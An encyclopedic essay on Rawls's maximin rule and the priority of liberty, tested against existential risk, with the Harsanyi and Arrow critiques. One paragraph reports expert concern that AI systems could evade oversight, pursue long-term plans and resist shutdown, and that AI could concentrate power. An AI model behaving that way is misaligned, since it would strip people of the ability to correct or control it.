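# Maximin reasoning in Rawls's original position and existential risk from AI

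## The original position, the maximin rule and the possibility of extinction

The original position is a thought experiment about justice that the American philosopher John Rawls published in 1971. In it, people choose the basic rules of their society before they know who they will be in that society. Rawls argued that they would pay close attention to the worst position they might end up in, and that partly for this reason they would put equal basic liberties ahead of any economic gain. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls discussed bad outcomes such as slavery, serfdom and the loss of religious freedom, but not human extinction. If extinction is included, a cautious chooser must also guard against it, and it is no longer clear that liberty comes first.

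### Choosing behind a veil

Social contract theories justify political arrangements by asking what people would agree to. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, took the idea from Locke, Rousseau and Kant and made it more abstract. The people in the original position, whom Rawls calls the parties, agree on principles for the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions. They do not set up a government or join a particular country. Rawls treats the original position as hypothetical, and a person enters it by reasoning under its restrictions.

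The restrictions stop people from bargaining for their own advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates the problem with Locke's version of the social contract, in which people know everything about their own circumstances. The rich and powerful can hold out for terms that suit them, and Locke accepted as legitimate a monarchy in which a small class of propertied white men had the vote. Edmonds (2025) gives a more everyday example in *Thought experiment 7*, where investment bankers and social workers tend to disagree about the fair rate of tax.

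Rawls's remedy is the veil of ignorance. The parties behind it do not know their class, their talents, their religion or what they value in life. They do not know how they feel about risk, so a party cannot choose cautiously out of timidity. They also do not know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do have general knowledge of economics, psychology and how political institutions tend to work. Since they all have the same information and nobody can tell which principles would favour them, an argument that convinces one party will convince them all.

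The parties in the original position do not know their own values, but Rawls argues that they can still choose because some things, which he calls primary goods, are useful whatever one's values turn out to be. These are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Each party tries to secure as large a share of them as possible, without envy and without any special wish to benefit the others. In a preface written in 1990, Rawls tied the list to two "moral powers" that citizens need to develop and exercise: the capacity for a sense of justice, and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. Survival is not on Rawls's list of social primary goods, though everything on the list depends on it.

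### The two principles and their order

According to Rawls, the parties would settle on two principles:

1. Each person has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can have as well.
2. Social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and must attach to positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

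The first half of the second principle is the difference principle, subject to a proviso about saving fairly for later generations. Rawls gives a definite list of basic liberties, which includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, liberty of conscience and thought, freedom of the person, the right to hold personal property, and protection from arbitrary arrest. He leaves out unlimited freedom of contract and the right to own factories and other means of production.

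Rawls puts the two principles in lexical order, which means that a society must satisfy the first before the second counts at all. The ordering forbids people from trading some of their political rights for a rise in income, however large the rise and even if they would happily make the trade.

This is the priority of liberty, and it has exceptions. A society may restrict a basic liberty for the sake of liberty itself, provided that a less extensive liberty strengthens the total system of liberties everyone shares and an unequal liberty is acceptable to those who have less of it. Rawls also allows restrictions where social conditions make it impossible to establish the liberties effectively, but only so far as the restrictions prepare the way for a time when they are no longer needed. He admitted that a lexical order looks extreme and said that in general it could not be strictly correct,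 but he thought it a good approximation under reasonably favourable conditions.

### Maximin

Suppose a traveller can drive to the airport by motorway or by back roads. The motorway takes 40 minutes on nineteen days out of twenty, and three hours on the twentieth, when there has been an accident. The back roads always take 70 minutes. Most textbooks on decision-making recommend maximising expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and choosing the option with the highest total. If only time matters, the motorway is better, with an average of 47 minutes. A traveller who follows maximin compares only the worst outcome of each route, three hours and 70 minutes, and takes the back roads. The traveller would make the same choice if the chance of an accident were one in a million, because maximin ignores probabilities.

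Whether maximin is sensible depends a good deal on what one gives up by following it. Rawls agreed that it is a poor guide to most choices. He reserved it for those in which probabilities are unknown or unreliable, gains above a secure minimum matter little, and the rejected options could have intolerable outcomes. He thought the original position was such a case. He wrote that his two principles are those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign them their place. The parties are as cautious as that person would be, though they do not believe there is an enemy.

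Economists also call the difference principle "maximin", because it tells a society to make its worst-off members as well off as possible. This second use causes confusion, but Rawls (1974) insisted in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that this standard of fair distribution and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". Extinction raises a problem first for the rule of choice, since it leaves no worst-off group to receive anything.

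### Existential catastrophe

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it as a risk that could bring intelligent life originating on Earth to an early end or permanently destroy most of its potential. An existential catastrophe is an event that does either. Extinction is only one of the four kinds of existential catastrophe that Bostrom distinguishes. In the other three, humanity survives, at least for a time, but loses its prospects.

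Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is dying out early. Some futures in which people survive also look about as bad. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which the survivors never rebuild, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. If the definition depends on what actually happens afterwards, people living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because they could not be certain that it would last.

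In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) adapt the idea of existential risk to Rawls's theory. They count as existential any catastrophe that would permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers. Extinction would do this, and irreversible oppression plausibly would too. Including oppression matters a great deal for Rawls's argument, because a government could build a tyranny with the same powers it might want for preventing extinction.

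AI could plausibly lead to either. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts for *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they describe how people could lose control of AI systems that can evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, and they report that experts differ widely on how likely this is. Tyranny could arise even if people kept control of AI, because a ruler who used machines to do the work of soldiers and officials would have less to fear from their refusal to obey. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* warns that AI could put unprecedented power in the hands of very few people and leave most of the world lastingly disempowered.

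### Liberty against survival

Would the parties let the avoidance of catastrophe override equal basic liberties? Huemer (2020) writes that political freedom has been almost entirely good so far, but that freedom combined with powerful technology creates existential risk.

The wording of Rawls's priority rule leaves open whether a society may restrict liberty to prevent extinction. The rule allows a society to restrict liberty only for the sake of liberty. An extinct species has no liberties, so one could say that any measure against extinction protects the whole system of liberty, but the rule would then permit almost anything a frightened government proposed. One could also say that survival is a different good from liberty, but the rule would then seem to forbid even a small, temporary restriction that would save everyone.

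Putting survival first in the lexical order does not work either. Rawls pointed out that a principle can come first only if a society can satisfy it; otherwise the later principles never apply. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, as Bostrom notes, and there will always be another precaution to take. A principle that required minimising the risk first would therefore prevent the other principles of justice from ever applying. Anyone who wants survival to override liberty has to say how much danger justifies how much restriction.

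The conflict is also limited to certain precautions. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) presents an essay that calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Such a ban would be drastic, but it would mainly restrict what companies may build and own, and Rawls does not count that freedom among the basic liberties. The priority of liberty applies when precautions go further, for example by censoring research, searching private computers without a warrant or suspending elections.

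Rawls thought that questions of justice arise between generations, and he mentioned saving, the conservation of natural resources and even genetic policy, but Porter and Gibbons find no discussion of existential risk in his work and scarcely any in the enormous literature on him. This is partly because the vocabulary is recent. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, date the concept of existential risk to the early twenty-first century. But people in 1971 had been living with the threat of nuclear war for two decades, so vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, observes that even writers on climate justice, where the idea is relevant, have generally avoided the term.

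Only a few writings, all recent, connect the two subjects. Porter and Gibbons go furthest, arguing that extinction risk gives the parties a reason to reject equal political liberty as a requirement of justice. Writing on AI tends to give Rawls only a paragraph or two. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) uses the veil to look for values that AI systems could fairly follow, and suggests that people behind it would probably want AI to be safe from accident and misuse. That seems right, but it leaves open what they would give up for safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) instead imagines AIs behind the veil, who might leave humans out of the contract, much as humans who try the exercise rarely consider that they could turn out to be a cow.

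### Two charters

Rawls says that the parties decide on the foundation charter of their society. Suppose they have two charters to choose from. The liberty-first charter never allows anyone to restrict basic liberties to reduce the risk of extinction. The safety-first charter allows such restrictions. The table shows the value of each possible outcome and its probability under each charter. All the numbers are assumptions made for illustration.

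| Outcome | Assumed value | Probability under the liberty-first charter | Probability under the safety-first charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and surviving | 100 | 1 − *p* | 0 |
| Surviving with restricted liberties | 80 | 0 | 88% |
| Permanent tyranny | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Extinction | 0 | *p* | 2% |

Here *p* is the probability that humanity dies out if it keeps the liberty-first charter. It has no fixed value because people disagree about it so much. It would be a mistake to use an AI researcher's "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, because according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction by the term and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

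The safety-first charter carries a 10% chance of permanent tyranny, because emergency powers can fall to people who never give them back, and a 2% chance of extinction, because precautions can fail. This example is generous to the liberty-first charter in giving it no chance of tyranny, since a small group could presumably use AI to seize power in a free society too.

The values are just as open to dispute. Someone who thinks endless oppression is worse than no human life at all would swap the last two. The scale also doesn't specify whether it measures the good of the people alive when the catastrophe happens or of everyone who might have lived after them. Putting freedom and survival on one scale already departs from Rawls. If freedom is worth 100 and restricted survival 80, a large enough cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh the lost liberty. A lexical order is meant to rule out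 such trade-offs, at least when liberty would be exchanged for wealth.

The parties would have less information than a reader of the table, because the veil hides all the probabilities from them, including the 2%, the 10% and *p*.

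## 1971: how Rawls argued from uncertainty to equal liberty

Only some of Rawls's arguments for equal liberty use maximin. He makes the maximin argument in section 26 of *A Theory of Justice*, and elsewhere in the book he gives reasons for protecting liberty that would hold even if the parties knew the odds. These reasons have to be considered separately because extinction affects some of them much more than others.

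### A table of gains and losses

Rawls introduces maximin with a table. A person must choose among three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances holds. The person has no opponent, and the choice does not affect the circumstances.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 |
| B | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 |
| C | $500 | $600 | $800 |

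The worst result is a loss of $700 under A, a loss of $800 under B, and a gain of $500 under C. Someone who follows maximin therefore chooses C and gives up the chance of $1,200 or $1,400.

C also has the highest average gain if the three circumstances are equally likely, at $633 against $433 for both A and B. Maximising the average leads to a different choice from maximin only when circumstance 1 is fairly unlikely. If it has one chance in ten, and the other two are equally likely, B averages $865 and C only $680, so a person who maximises the average would choose B even though maximin still favours C.

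In the 1999 revised edition, Rawls moved the table to a footnote, where the $500 gain from C appears as a loss. This must be a misprint, since the same footnote still describes C as gaining five hundred dollars. Maximin would favour C even with the wrong figure, but C would then have the lowest average if the outcomes were equally likely.

Rawls gives the results in money rather than satisfaction because the parties have to compare outcomes by the primary goods they would receive.

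### The three conditions

Rawls calls maximin a "rule of thumb" for special circumstances. He takes his three conditions for using it from the economist William Fellner:

1. The person choosing has no reliable knowledge of how likely the outcomes are.
2. The person cares very little, if at all, about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

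He adds that the case for maximin is clearest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. Stephen Gardiner later used the same conditions to defend precautions against climate change. The table of gains and losses doesn't obviously meet them, since many people would care about the difference between $500 and $1,400, and many could live with losing $800. So the table illustrates what maximin recommends, but it doesn't show that the recommendation is wise.

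Rawls argues that the original position meets the conditions for using maximin. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties have only the vaguest knowledge of likelihoods. Because they cannot even list the possible states of their society, Rawls speaks only of an analogy between his principles and maximin, which he calls a "heuristic device".

In section 28, Rawls argues against relying on the principle of insufficient reason, which says that people who know nothing about the odds should treat every possibility as equally likely. A party who followed it would assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose the principles that made the average life go best. Rawls replies that a probability must rest on some knowledge of the facts if it is to guide so serious a decision. He adds that the parties must be able to defend their choice to their descendants, who will live with the consequences,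 and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for others than for themselves.

Rawls thinks that his two principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, so the parties have little reason to try for more. He says that this argument is "practically decisive" if the priority of liberty can be established, because people who put liberty first do not want to gain wealth at its expense. In section 26 Rawls uses the priority of liberty to support maximin, so he could not also use maximin to prove that priority without arguing in a circle. He leaves the proof to later chapters.

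The intolerable outcomes come from the rival theory, utilitarianism, which holds that a society should maximize total or average well-being. A utilitarian might have to accept slavery or serfdom if the benefits to everyone else were large enough. Rawls does not claim this would ever happen, and he says there is no need to consider how likely it is. He thinks the parties would be unwise to take the chance when they have another option that rules slavery out.

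In the same section, Rawls addresses a well-known difficulty with maximin. Suppose one option pays either nothing or *n* dollars, and another pays either 1/*n* dollars or one dollar. If *n* is 2, it may be sensible to take the guaranteed 50 cents. If *n* is a million, maximin requires giving up a possible million dollars for a guaranteed ten-thousandth of a cent. Rawls replies that such choices do not arise in designing a society. Where people have equal liberties and a fair chance at the better positions, the prospects of the rich and the poor tend to rise together, and an enormous gain for some will not depend on a penny's difference to others. This reply concerns incomes and would not help with a choice in which humanity might end, because economic institutions do nothing to keep those stakes small.

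### Promises and convictions

In section 29 Rawls gives a reason for caution that relies less on maximin. The parties are making a final agreement, and they must be able to keep it however things turn out. Someone who accepted a utilitarian charter in the hope of a better life, and then turned out to be a slave, would find it very hard to keep and would remember that a safer charter had been available. Rawls calls this problem the strains of commitment. The parties still look at the worst that could happen to them, but their reason is that one should not promise what one may be unable to do. Rawls adds that if all the available options carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside. This qualification becomes important if extinction is possible.

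His argument for liberty of conscience, in section 33, needs even less uncertainty. The parties assume that they have religious or moral obligations, but they don't know what these are or whether most people share them. Rawls grants, for the sake of argument, that a party is more likely than not to belong to the majority. He says that a party who gambled on this by accepting a charter that let the dominant religion suppress the others would still show that they did not take their convictions seriously. Even a party with a 90% chance of being in the majority would refuse, because people regard such obligations as absolutely binding and cannot set them aside in return for other advantages.

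A utilitarian might answer that suppressing a religion never increases well-being in practice, so believers would be safe under a utilitarian charter too. Rawls replies that if this is true, the parties lose nothing by guaranteeing liberty directly, and if it is false, they may lose a great deal by leaving liberty unguaranteed. He also imagines a father defending the choice to his son, who could not complain that equal liberty neglected his interests, because any advantages of the other principles are uncertain and he will want his freedom whatever he comes to believe.

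Rawls thinks the same kind of reasoning applies to other freedoms, though he admits it is not always as convincing. Losing the vote is a serious harm, but it does not usually force anyone to break a sacred duty.

### Wealth and self-respect

Rawls gives his general argument for putting liberty first in section 82, near the end of the book. In the first edition, he bases it on what happens as a society grows richer. People meet their most urgent needs first, so further wealth goes to less urgent ones. Liberty also becomes easier to use, and people insist more on pursuing their spiritual and cultural interests and on having some control over the laws. Rawls concludes that beyond some point it is irrational for the parties to accept less liberty in return for more wealth, because any unmet material wants are no longer pressing enough to justify the exchange.

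This argument is about how much wealth and liberty are worth to people. It does not depend on uncertainty, since it would hold even for someone who knew exactly what their life would be like. But it supports one of the conditions for maximin, because it explains why the parties would care little about gains above the minimum.

Rawls later decided that the argument contained "a serious mistake". He rewrote the opening paragraphs of section 82 in 1975 for the German translation, and the 1999 English edition includes the new version. In this version, the parties have a "highest-order interest" in being free to form and revise their aims, even their most fundamental ones. They protect this freedom first, and only then seek the means to pursue their aims, whatever those turn out to be. The ranking no longer depends on the declining value of wealth, although a society must still meet people's basic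 needs before the ranking takes full effect.

Both editions also contain an argument from self-respect, which Rawls describes as perhaps the main primary good. People need to feel that others value them. If their standing depended on relative wealth, one person could rise only if someone else fell. A society can avoid this contest by giving everyone the same standing as a citizen, through the same basic liberties. People who accepted fewer liberties than others would weaken their own political position and publicly accept that they were inferior. This argument doesn't depend on maximin either, because the parties can see in advance that unequal citizenship humiliates those who have less of it.

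### Equal liberty and its priority

These arguments give the parties good reason to guarantee equal basic liberties. Further argument is needed to show that liberty should have lexical priority, meaning that no economic gain could justify any loss of it.

Suppose a charter guarantees all the basic liberties but allows a slight reduction in everyone's freedom of assembly if this would greatly raise the incomes of the poorest. Nobody under this charter is enslaved or has to give up a religion. The parties could accept its worst outcome and keep their agreement, so neither maximin nor the strains of commitment gives them a strong reason to reject it. Taylor (2003) points out in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* that the 
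restriction also doesn't obviously damage anyone's self-respect, since it is small and applies to everyone equally.

The declining value of wealth does not justify lexical priority either. Suppose that having *w* units of wealth contributes 100 − 100/*w* points to how well a person's life goes. Someone with 50 units already has 98 of the 100 points that wealth can provide, so they should not give up a liberty worth 10 points for any sum of money. But a restriction that cost them only one point could still be worth accepting for enough money. As the person gets richer, the restrictions worth accepting become smaller but never disappear, and lexical priority forbids all of them.

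Religious liberty is the strongest case for lexical priority, because believers may regard their obligations as absolute. Even here, Rawls says only that the strength of these obligations seems to require a lexical order "at least when applied to freedom of conscience". In section 39, after stating the priority rule in full, he says that he has yet to give a systematic argument for it and refers the reader to section 82.

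Another problem is that maximin can settle the matter only if the parties agree on which position is worst. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that the worst-off person under the priority rule may be a poor person who would gladly exchange political liberty for money (quoted in Pomona College's *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*).

### Favourable conditions

Rawls puts liberty first in some societies but not all. He calls the two principles in lexical order the special conception of justice, and he treats it as one case of a general conception. Under the general conception, a society distributes all social primary goods, including liberty, equally unless an unequal distribution benefits those who have least. Liberty has no special rank, so a large enough economic gain can make up for a loss of it.

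The special conception applies once people can effectively exercise their basic liberties, and in the original position the parties assume that their society has reached this stage. Rawls mentions "a certain level of wealth" but gives no figure. Below the threshold, some liberties can be restricted sooner than others. He thinks that unequal voting rights might conceivably have been permissible in the eighteenth century, but that serfdom and religious intolerance were not. Even when conditions are bad, he wants to use the ranking as a guide for as long as possible and to fall back on the general conception only in the most extreme cases.

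A threat of extinction does not clearly put a society below this threshold. A rich democracy could hold elections and protect free speech up to the day of the catastrophe, so its citizens could still exercise their liberties. Rawls wrote the proviso for societies too poor or too disordered to establish liberty, and a society in danger of extinction may be neither.

### Extinction among the outcomes

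Extinction is surely an outcome the parties could hardly accept, and a charter that forbids every restriction of liberty, even one that would prevent extinction, could lead to it. Rawls rejects utilitarianism because it might permit slavery, without asking how likely that is. By the same standard, the parties can count extinction against the liberty-first charter without asking how likely it is. The condition about intolerable outcomes then seems to support survival as strongly as it supports liberty.

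The parties can rule out slavery by choosing the two principles, but they have no charter that rules out extinction. Humanity can die out under either of the two charters in the example, so if extinction is the worst outcome, their worst outcomes are equal and maximin alone favours neither. Neither charter guarantees a satisfactory minimum, so the parties cannot be indifferent to everything above it. By Rawls's own qualification, the strains of commitment also do not matter if the risks are similar. If they count at all, they count against permanent tyranny, because people living under it would have to keep honouring the agreement and an extinct population would not.

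The other arguments for liberty do not settle the question, because most of them compare liberty with wealth. People may care less about money as they grow richer, but not about staying alive. A temporary restriction on liberty that applies equally to everyone need not damage anyone's self-respect. The argument from conscience is stronger, since some believers would rather die than betray their faith. But extinction would also end the practice of that faith, and the parties want their descendants to be free to practise their own faiths.

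Rawls comes closest to weighing life against liberty when he discusses prisoners of war. He imagines city-states that have always killed their captives and now agree to enslave them instead. He thinks this could be an improvement, provided the slavery is not hereditary or too harsh, since everyone risks capture. He expects the states to give up slavery in time and exchange prisoners. So he allows that a severe loss of liberty can be better than death, at least for a while and where the alternative is worse for the people who lose their liberty.

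Another of his examples is closer to a precaution. Rival religious sects are collecting weapons, and the government bans the weapons. To make the ban enforceable, it punishes anyone whose house contains a weapon, even someone who did not know it was there. Rawls accepts that this is an injustice, but he thinks citizens might agree to it if the penalties are not too severe, because armed bands would threaten their freedom more than the law would.

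In section 34 Rawls allows a government to limit liberty of conscience to protect public order, but only on evidence that everyone can accept, and only if the harm is "reasonably certain or imminent". A possible harm is not enough, and in some cases even a probable one is not. A disputed risk of extinction would fail this test, though parties following maximin would give it great weight. The test makes sense for religious violence because a government that acts late can still restore order, whereas no government would be left to act after an extinction.

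## 1973 to 1975: Arrow and Harsanyi against maximin, and Rawls's replies

The economist Harsanyi (1975) made the sharpest criticism of maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. He admired the original position, calling it a potentially very powerful tool for thinking about justice, and had published his own version of it in 1953, four years before Rawls first used the idea. He agreed with Rawls that just principles are those people would choose without knowing their own place in society. But he thought rational people in that position would maximise expected utility, and so would be utilitarians. If he was right, the parties have no reason to give absolute priority to either liberty or survival.

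### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts so soon that the only way to get there in time is to fly, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of taking the New York job is being stuck in a poor job, while the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. Anyone who follows maximin must therefore stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be.

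A person who maximises expected utility can weigh the danger against the benefit. Suppose they value death at 0, the New York job at 99 and the Chicago job at 100. They should fly if the chance of a crash is below 1%, and the chance on an ordinary flight is far lower. Harsanyi adds that someone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, and would soon end up in a mental institution.

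Rawls could accept most of this. He had reserved maximin for choices in which probabilities are unknown and gains above a secure minimum matter little. People know roughly how rarely planes crash, and a much better job matters to most of them, so the example meets neither condition. Harsanyi replies, with examples but no proof, that maximin leads to sensible choices only where maximising expected utility would lead to almost equally good results, and to the wrong choices wherever the two rules really differ.

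Harsanyi's example also depends on the simplifying assumption that the chance of dying soon from anything other than a plane crash is zero. In reality a taxi could kill someone on the way to work in New York. Once both jobs carry some risk of death, maximin no longer favours either, just as it favours neither of the two charters. So the complaint that maximin is absurdly cautious doesn't quite fit the choice between the charters. The problem there is that maximin ignores whether the risk of extinction is 2% or 30%, which the parties would surely care about.

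### An equal chance of being anyone

In Harsanyi's version of the original position, a person compares societies as if they had the same chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* people in them. The expected utility of joining a society is then:

(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

Here *u*₁ stands for how well life goes for the first person, *u*₂ for the second, and so on. This is just the average utility of the society's members, so a person who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average. Suppose one society has three people whose lives are worth 20, 50 and 80, and another has three whose lives are worth 40, 45 and 50. The averages are 50 and 45, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first society, while someone following maximin prefers the second. (The comparison is simple because both societies have three members. It becomes much harder when the number of people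 can vary, and extinction leaves nobody to average over.)

Harsanyi gives two reasons for assuming equal chances. One is the principle of insufficient reason, which Rawls had rejected as too weak a basis for so serious a decision. The other is moral, since equal chances can express the principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight to begin with. On this second reading, the party assumes a 1/*n* chance of being any given person because this is fair, not because they believe the chances are equal.

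Either way, 1/*n* is a party's chance of being a particular person, not the chance that their society will collapse or die out. The parties need another kind of probability for that, and Harsanyi argues that a rational person cannot avoid having one. He imagines offering someone one of two free bets. The first pays $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election, and the second pays $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish. Someone who takes the first acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning, and someone who takes the second acts as if the chance is at most even. By the same reasoning, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, even if they never think about probabilities.

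People's choices do not always fit this argument. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, describes a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn contains 51 red balls and 49 white ones. A second urn also contains 100 red and white balls, but nobody knows how many of each. People first choose an urn to draw from and win $10 if the ball is red. Then they choose again and win $10 if the ball is white. Many choose the first urn both times. Their first choice makes sense if they think the second urn has fewer than 51 red balls, but their second makes sense only if they think it has more than 51. No single estimate explains both choices, and many people still want the first urn after someone points this out.

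Harsanyi could answer that these people are irrational, since his argument is about how people should choose. But preferring known odds is not obviously foolish, and the parties know much less about their society than anyone knows about the second urn.

Rawls had also said that a cautious choice would be easier to defend to one's descendants. Harsanyi replies that everyone except the worst-off person could complain that their ancestor had sacrificed their interests for the sake of a position they had very little chance of occupying.

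### Arrow on caution and liberty

Arrow (1973), also an economist, had already made a related point in a more sympathetic review, *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. He accepted that people choosing the shape of a whole life might reasonably be very averse to risk. But he described concern with the worst outcome alone as an extreme form of risk aversion and thought it had unacceptable results. For example, maximin would apparently require society to fund medical procedures that could keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if the cost reduced everyone else to poverty.

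Rawls had tried to answer this kind of objection by arguing that in a just society the prospects of rich and poor rise together. Arrow thought this was clearly false as a general claim, since a government can cut both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He added that if it were true, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, and Rawls would have no reason to insist on the difference between them.

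Arrow also showed that maximin is a limiting case of average utilitarianism. Let *U* be a measure of how well off each person is, and let *a* be a positive number that is larger the more a chooser dislikes risk. A very cautious utilitarian could then rank societies by this formula, in which the sum runs over everyone in the society:

*W* = (Σ *U*⁻ᵃ)^(−1/*a*)

Suppose two people have scores of 20 and 100 in society X, and 25 and 30 in society Y. If *a* is 1, *W* is 16.7 for X and 13.6 for Y, so X is better. If *a* is 5, *W* is 20.0 for X and 23.4 for Y, so Y is better. As *a* grows without limit, *W* approaches the score of the worst-off person, 20 in X and 25 in Y, and these are the scores that maximin compares. So maximin need not differ in kind from Harsanyi's rule. Someone who followed it would be a utilitarian with unlimited aversion to risk, and Rawls would have to explain why the parties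 should be that cautious.

Arrow's comments on liberty do not depend on any of this. Rawls had argued that people who are wealthy enough will not give up liberty for more wealth. Arrow called this an "empirical judgment" and left readers to decide how far to rely on it. If it is correct, Arrow argued, utilitarians will also put liberty first, because they want to satisfy people's preferences and everybody prefers liberty. If it is incorrect, this argument gives the parties no reason to put liberty first. The objection has less force against Rawls's 1975 version, which relies on the parties' highest-order interest in being free to revise their aims. Whether people would trade away liberty is still worth asking about extinction, since those who would never give up a liberty for money might give one up to stay alive.

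Another of Arrow's worries bears directly on disputes about existential risk. The parties are supposed to share all general knowledge, but people disagree about what is known, and hiding their interests from them does not settle those factual disagreements. Arrow imagines a Catholic who agrees to reason behind the veil but insists that every sensible person there would know Catholicism is true. Such a person could support suppressing other religions without any bias towards their own position. In the same way, someone convinced that AI will kill everyone could support the safety-first charter, and someone convinced that the danger is imaginary could support the liberty-first charter.

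### Rawls's replies

Rawls answered his critics in two articles in 1974. In one, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, he tried to defend the difference principle without relying on the maximin rule. That defense avoids the Chicago example, which is still an objection to the rule.

The same article contains a reply to Harsanyi, who had circulated his criticisms before he published them. In one of his examples, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for only one. The first patient is otherwise healthy, and the second is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle would require the doctor to treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, contrary to common sense. Rawls replied that the principle was "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant for small-scale decisions by doctors or universities.

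In a postscript, Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". A government that allocates doctors and hospital beds must choose between favouring the patients who would benefit most and those who are most hopelessly ill, and in any large country this choice affects several hundred thousand people. He asked whether Rawls believed that the basic principles of morality change above a certain number of people, and if so, what determined that number.

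Rawls has a better answer than Harsanyi allows, because a doctor and a constitution differ in kind as well as in size. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, points to Rawls's claim that the right principle for regulating a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. Rawls designed his principles for the basic institutions that shape everyone's life from the start, so a hospital can apply its own rules for scarce drugs without contradicting them. Still, a national health system comes close to being a basic institution. Rawls measures people's positions by income, liberties and other primary goods, and Arrow had noticed that this leaves out health. A person with haemophilia might need treatment costing $4,000 a year, a large sum in 1973, just to be about as safe from bleeding as anyone else, and so would be worse off than a healthy person with the same income. If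 Rawls adds health to the list, he has to say how much wealth a given amount of health is worth, and he had hoped to avoid such comparisons.

Adding survival to the list would raise the same difficulty. Rawls also cannot set extinction aside as a small-scale matter, since no decision could be larger than one about whether humanity survives.

Rawls (1974) addressed the charge of extreme caution in his other article that year, a reply to the economists Sidney Alexander and Richard Musgrave. He treats the parties' aversion to risk as a consequence of the original position, not as an assumption about their characters. On his view, anyone in their situation would be cautious, however adventurous in ordinary life. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that Rawls had simply made the parties timid, but it does not show that they should be so cautious that they ignore probabilities.

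Rawls eventually gave maximin a smaller part in his theory. According to Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, he acknowledged in 2001 that his argument could do without it, and he accepted some blame for the common belief that he had derived the difference principle from the maximin rule. The remaining argument directly compares the minimum his principles guarantee with the intolerable positions that utilitarianism might allow.

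### A disagreement about morality

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute*, thinks that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions mainly because they set up their versions of the original position to express different moral ideals. In his view neither of them won, and the many commentators who concluded that Harsanyi did, because he had the better theory of rational choice, have misunderstood what the argument was about. He thinks the dispute shows what a person has to assume about morality to reach Rawls's principles, and what they have to assume to reach average utility.

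Both men's writings give good evidence for this reading. Harsanyi himself says that equal chances may express a moral principle, in which case someone who rejects them is not making a mistake about probability. Rawls rejects them partly for a moral reason. He thinks that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person, for whom a gain in one part of life can make up for a loss in another. When one person loses and someone else gains, the person who loses is not compensated. A chooser who averages over everyone's lives, as if each might be their own, ignores this difference.

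They also disagreed about what it means to treat a person merely as a means, a question decision theory cannot settle. Rawls thought that utilitarians do this when they sacrifice one person's interests to produce a greater total benefit. Harsanyi replied that a patient who does not get the antibiotic has not been used for anything, since the doctor takes nothing that belonged to him. Arrow thought the charge applied at least as well to Rawls, who wants talented people to use their abilities for the benefit of the less talented.

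Weithman has recently strengthened the case against the assumption of equal chances. He notes that Harsanyi sometimes describes it as an equal chance of occupying each social position, and sometimes also requires the parties to imagine having each person's aims and preferences, which is much more demanding. Weithman's main target is the philosopher Lara Buchak, who uses a weaker version in which the parties know how many people would belong to each social class under each principle they consider. He argues that for some principles nobody could have this information. He also argues that the parties should not use it even if they had it, because a choice of fundamental principles has to reflect moral ideals that go beyond impartiality.

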